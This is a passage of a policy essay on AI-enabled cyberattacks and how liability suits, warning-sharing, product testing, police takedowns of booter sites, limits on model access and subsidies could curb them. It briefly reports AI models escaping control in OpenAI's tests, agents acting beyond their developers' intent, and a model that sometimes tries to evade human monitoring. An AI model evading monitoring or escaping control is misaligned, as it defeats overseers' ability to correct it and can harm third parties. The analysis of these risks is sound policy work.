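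California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, and if each counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 in total. If each misled user counted as one violation instead, and there were a million such users, they would owe $5 billion.

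California's suit against OpenAI is less than three weeks old, and its claims remain allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Google, Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*). Those incidents support OpenAI's complaint of unequal treatment, but they are also a reason for a rule that covers all the labs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make companies liable for what they build.

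The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In early December it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

Neither the suit nor the draft clearly applies to a lab whose model helps a criminal. California's main allegations concern OpenAI's own tests, in which no outsider directed the attack. The draft's wording best fits runaway agents. If a model breaks into a hospital because a criminal told it to, the user intended the action, so the clause might apply only if "unintended" refers to the developer's intentions.

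Other efforts come closer to making AI sellers pay for losses. Florida's suit of June 2026 alleges that ChatGPT facilitates violence and treats the chatbot as a product subject to liability (The Decoder, *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*). A bill by the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for US states. It would make developers who publish an AI model's weights liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe that others cause with the model. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses with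 Jahangir (2026) the gaps this left.

Liability for misuse could outweigh a lab's interest in selling protection. Suppose a rise in attacks would cost victims $500 million and cost a lab $40 million, after counting its extra security sales. The lab should be willing to spend up to $40 million to prevent the rise. If it also had to pay a tenth of the victims' losses, that limit would increase to $90 million.

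### Proof, carelessness and small firms

It would often be hard to prove that a model caused a particular loss. Suppose criminals attempt 100 break-ins and 50 succeed, but only 40 would have succeeded without the model. The model caused ten of the break-ins, but nobody can tell which ten, so the chance that it caused any given victim's loss is 20%. A court that asks whether the model more likely than not caused the harm would reject all 50 claims. The lab would pay the right total if it paid a fifth of every loss, but courts seldom divide damages this way.

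Strict liability makes a company pay even if it was careful, but it does not remove the difficulty of proving what caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would spare victims from proving negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, but they would presumably still have to show that the model caused the harm. British banks face a much easier question, since their records show who sent the money and who received it.

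Another objection is that people who expect a refund will take less care. The British evidence gives little support to this so far. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and 0.5% by value because the customer had invented the scam. Banks told Frontier that carelessness is hard to prove, so these figures may be too low. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so the effect could grow as more people learn of it. The £100 deduction gives customers some reason to be careful, but mainly with small payments, because they bear all of an £80 loss and only 5% of a £2,000 one.

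Liability can also lead companies to buy protection that looks good in court, mostly when they can avoid paying by showing that they took reasonable care. A well-known security product may then be worth more to a company than a routine repair that prevents more break-ins. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would go further. It appears to protect AI developers from liability for some very serious harms if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Publishing a protocol costs far less than following a good one. Britain's refund rule largely avoids this problem because a bank with excellent controls still pays when a scam gets through.

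Strict rules are harder on small firms. At most of the British payment firms Frontier studied, yearly refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6%. Frontier found no clear evidence that firms had left the market, though some might stop serving customers who seem likely to fall for scams.

AI developers could face much larger claims. A lab with $50 million cannot pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent that disaster than one costing $50 million. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged careless labs more, but it might drive small labs out of business or stop them from publishing their model weights. Liability would make the labs subject to it more careful, but some attackers would instead download models from developers in countries that do not enforce liability judgments.

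## Shared defence, independent testing and limits on release

Some ways to interrupt self-sustaining demand do not require a victim to win in court. Companies can warn one another about attackers, and outsiders can test whether protective products work. Police can close businesses that sell attacks, and AI developers can limit access to their most dangerous models. Companies and governments can also give protection to organisations that cannot afford it.

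### Sharing warnings

Suppose a fraudster uses one account to collect money from customers of 20 banks. If each bank learns about the account only from its own first victim, at least 20 people lose money. Only one person might lose money if the first bank warns the others at once. Sharing warnings mainly blocks displacement, because the fraudster gains little by moving to a bank that already knows about the account. Organisations that do not receive the warnings may still see more attacks.

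Many industries share warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). A member reports details such as the address of a fake website, and the centre removes anything that identifies the member and passes the warning on. The Multi-State ISAC does this for thousands of American public bodies and helps them respond to incidents, according to *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026).

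Companies are reluctant to share information about attacks, partly because a report may reveal a break-in or contain customers' personal data. A 2015 US law gave them some legal protection for sharing, despite objections from privacy groups, which feared that personal data would reach the government. Sharing also takes staff time and mostly benefits others, so Bono expects companies to do too little of it.

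Another reason security companies hold back information is that they sell it. *The Consequence of Non-cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) studied companies that banks hire to get fake banking websites removed. These companies did not fully share their lists of these sites, so many stayed up longer because the company responsible for removing them did not know that others had already found them. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading sellers' data on 22 groups of attackers that both sellers said they tracked. On average, only 2.5–4% of the entries overlapped. Pooling the data would therefore give customers much more information, although some of it may be useless.

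Whether pooling attack data strengthens the largest platforms depends on who runs the pool. Suppose one security company sees 60% of attacks and a rival sees a different 10%. If they share everything through a neutral body, both see 70%, so the rival gains far more. The large company may prefer to keep its data and win the rival's customers instead. If it runs the pool inside its own product, it can gain the shared data as well as the customers.

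### Testing products

Independent tests help counter exaggeration by giving buyers a way to check claims. Every year since 2019, MITRE, an American non-profit, has tested software that detects intruders. Its staff imitate the methods of real criminals or spies and record what each product detects.

Vendors have been leaving the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations. Techzine reports that 30 took part in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew in 2025. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that withdrawing would let Microsoft focus its resources on its own security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks gave similar reasons. Microsoft had used its evaluation result in advertising as recently as December 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection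 Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told the magazine that the test takes a lot of vendors' time and that MITRE may have made the 2025 version too hard. A forum where vendors helped set the test's aims had also lapsed, and MITRE planned to revive it for 2026.

The 2024 test had started to record how many alerts each product raised. A test that counted only detections would give full marks to a product that detected every attack by raising alerts constantly.

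Some critics think the vendors were right to leave. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which took part in 2025, said the tests had become "vendor theater" that produced publicity instead of better security. An analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming a score of 100% has probably shown only part of its results, used unrealistic settings or treated the test as a competition. Palo Alto Networks claimed 100% for its two previous tests in the statement announcing its withdrawal.

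In theory, a vendor that refuses a test should lose sales because buyers will suspect the worst. Refusal is less likely to reduce sales when several market leaders refuse together, since buyers can hardly avoid them all. Governments and other large customers could bring these vendors back to testing by refusing to buy untested products. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* still strongly supports outside testing because buyers often cannot see how a security product works. But MITRE's test imitates known attackers, so its results are weak evidence of how well a product will work once attackers have adapted to it.

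### Punishing false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against sellers whose claims are false or lack evidence. In November 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools and other venues, of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the complaint, a school's scanners missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used it to stab a student. Laptops and water bottles did set off alarms. Evolv agreed to stop making such claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but paid no fine. The company said the case was about its past marketing, not whether the scanners were effective.

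In April 2025 the FTC announced a similar settlement with Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The agency cited a test in which the detector was right only 53% of the time on general writing, and alleged that Workado had trained it on academic writing alone. The settlement required Workado to notify customers and to have evidence for any future accuracy claims, but Workado did not pay a fine either.

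A seller that expects no fine may decide that exaggeration is worth the risk. The cases also concern claims about how well a product works, which a regulator can test. A prediction that AI attacks will soon become far more common is much harder to disprove, and a seller may sincerely believe it. Stricter enforcement also has opponents in government. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its earlier orders and drop or change any that unduly burdened AI innovation, though the agency finalized the Workado order the next month.

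### Closing sites that sell attacks

Police can reduce the threat itself, which also helps people who have bought no protection. The best evidence comes from police action against "booters", websites that let customers flood a target with traffic and knock it offline. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, reports typical prices of $10 to $20 a month. It uses the trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks would have happened without police action, then compares this with the number recorded by decoy servers. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), does the same for a larger operation, using four sets of attack records.

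The table's last column shows the percentage fall multiplied by its duration. For example, a 50% fall for two weeks would prevent one week's worth of attacks.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize one large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 | Collier and colleagues |
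| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 1.2–2.4 | Vu and colleagues |
| US authorities seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | | | Vu and colleagues |

HackForums, a large forum where booters found customers, closed the relevant section after an FBI agent telephoned its owner. This prevented more than any police seizure did. It made booters harder to find, which may have mattered more than closing any one of them.

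Many booters returned quickly after the later seizures. Of the 48 that the FBI closed in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 closed the following May returned, half within 42 hours. The sites that returned after the December seizures attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, but the number of attacks still recovered, presumably because customers had found new booters or other methods. Two booters that survived both rounds carried out more than half of the attacks that booters reported.

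These estimates are uncertain. Collier and colleagues first looked for unusual drops in attacks and then matched them to events, so a match could be a coincidence. Attacks often fall around Christmas, which may exaggerate the effect of the December 2022 seizures. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used records of internet traffic and also found only a temporary fall after the December 2018 operation.

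Warnings to customers may be better value. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones kept rising. The effect faded after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

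Few people openly defend booters, though operators often claim to sell tests of a website's resilience. Some police methods against them are more controversial. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters to frighten off customers, and Vu and colleagues note that such operations raise questions about entrapment. Vu and colleagues also found that many booters use commercial protection against traffic floods, partly because competitors attack them. Sellers of that protection can therefore have both attackers and victims as customers, although one seller, Cloudflare, helped with the seizures.

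*Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) says that limiting booter use to committed criminals would be a win. Police would probably have to act every few weeks to keep attacks down, and the failure of the second round suggests that repeating the same operation may not be enough.

### Limiting who gets dangerous models

AI developers can block the third route, in which their technology helps attackers, by limiting their strongest hacking models to approved users. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes two levels of Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders its mainline models for common security work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work, such as testing whether a flaw really lets an attacker in. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak.

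The more organisations a lab approves, the more likely a criminal is to gain access through one of them. If each of 2,000 organisations had a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of this happening at least once in a given year would be about 86%. The lab could cut off the attacker once it noticed, which it cannot do after publishing a model's weights. Critics such as Saxe object that restrictions hurt defenders while attackers turn to open-weight models.

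Moonshot tried to limit an open-weight model instead. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyberattack material from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
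| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the new model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. They made even less difference to attackers, who could already download DeepSeek's model. The cuts therefore kept the best score in this group at 85.7% instead of 90.5%. Such cuts would achieve more if every developer of open models made them.

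An attacker could also retrain the model on hacking material, and Moonshot cannot recall it. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The cuts also hinder defenders, some of whom use open models to study attacks that closed models refuse to examine.

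Moonshot's disclosure was still useful. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls it unusual for a model launch to explain how the company measured and reduced this ability. If other developers published the same comparison, governments could see how much safety each had gained by reducing this ability and how much of it remained.

### Free and subsidised protection

Protecting organisations that cannot afford their own defences reduces displacement, because it leaves attackers fewer easy targets. OpenAI's six-month, $1 billion Daybreak pledge covers training and support as well as access. It prioritises providers of essential services, such as water systems, and others with few resources, such as volunteer maintainers of open-source software. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure have long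 lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences.

OpenAI also stood to benefit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that the company was under scrutiny for the break-in at Hugging Face and was preparing to sell shares to the public. On the same day, OpenAI introduced a model that it said sometimes tries to evade human monitoring.

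If OpenAI spent the whole billion dollars on the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, each would get only $20,000 for six months. Continuing at that rate would cost each system $40,000 a year. A town-owned system might pay half of that for a while, because a separate deal described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) waives the licence fee and halves the normal price of usage for American governments at every level until the end of 2028. The discount covers Daybreak Blue but not Daybreak Red.

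A recipient's dependence on OpenAI will vary with how it uses the subsidy. Flaws stay fixed and trained staff keep their skills after the subsidy ends, but daily monitoring stops unless someone pays for it, and by 2028 a town may have built its procedures around OpenAI's products. Awarding the subsidy by lottery among eligible applicants would help to measure its effects on both security and dependence. Researchers could compare break-ins at winning and losing organisations, and count how many winners were still paying for Daybreak a year after the subsidy ended.

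Governments can provide protection without hoping to sell more of it later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, offers public bodies a free service that blocks connections to known malicious websites. But public provision can end suddenly. The US government helped fund the Multi-State ISAC until September 2025, when the centre began charging its members. A year later OpenAI announced a pilot with the centre to train and support local governments and water systems.

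Public agencies would also have to buy the best models from the labs or make do with open-weight ones. They too can ask for bigger budgets when people are afraid. But they can bargain for thousands of small organisations at once. They could buy from several labs and insist that each town keeps its own records of flaws and repairs, so that the town could change supplier without starting again.
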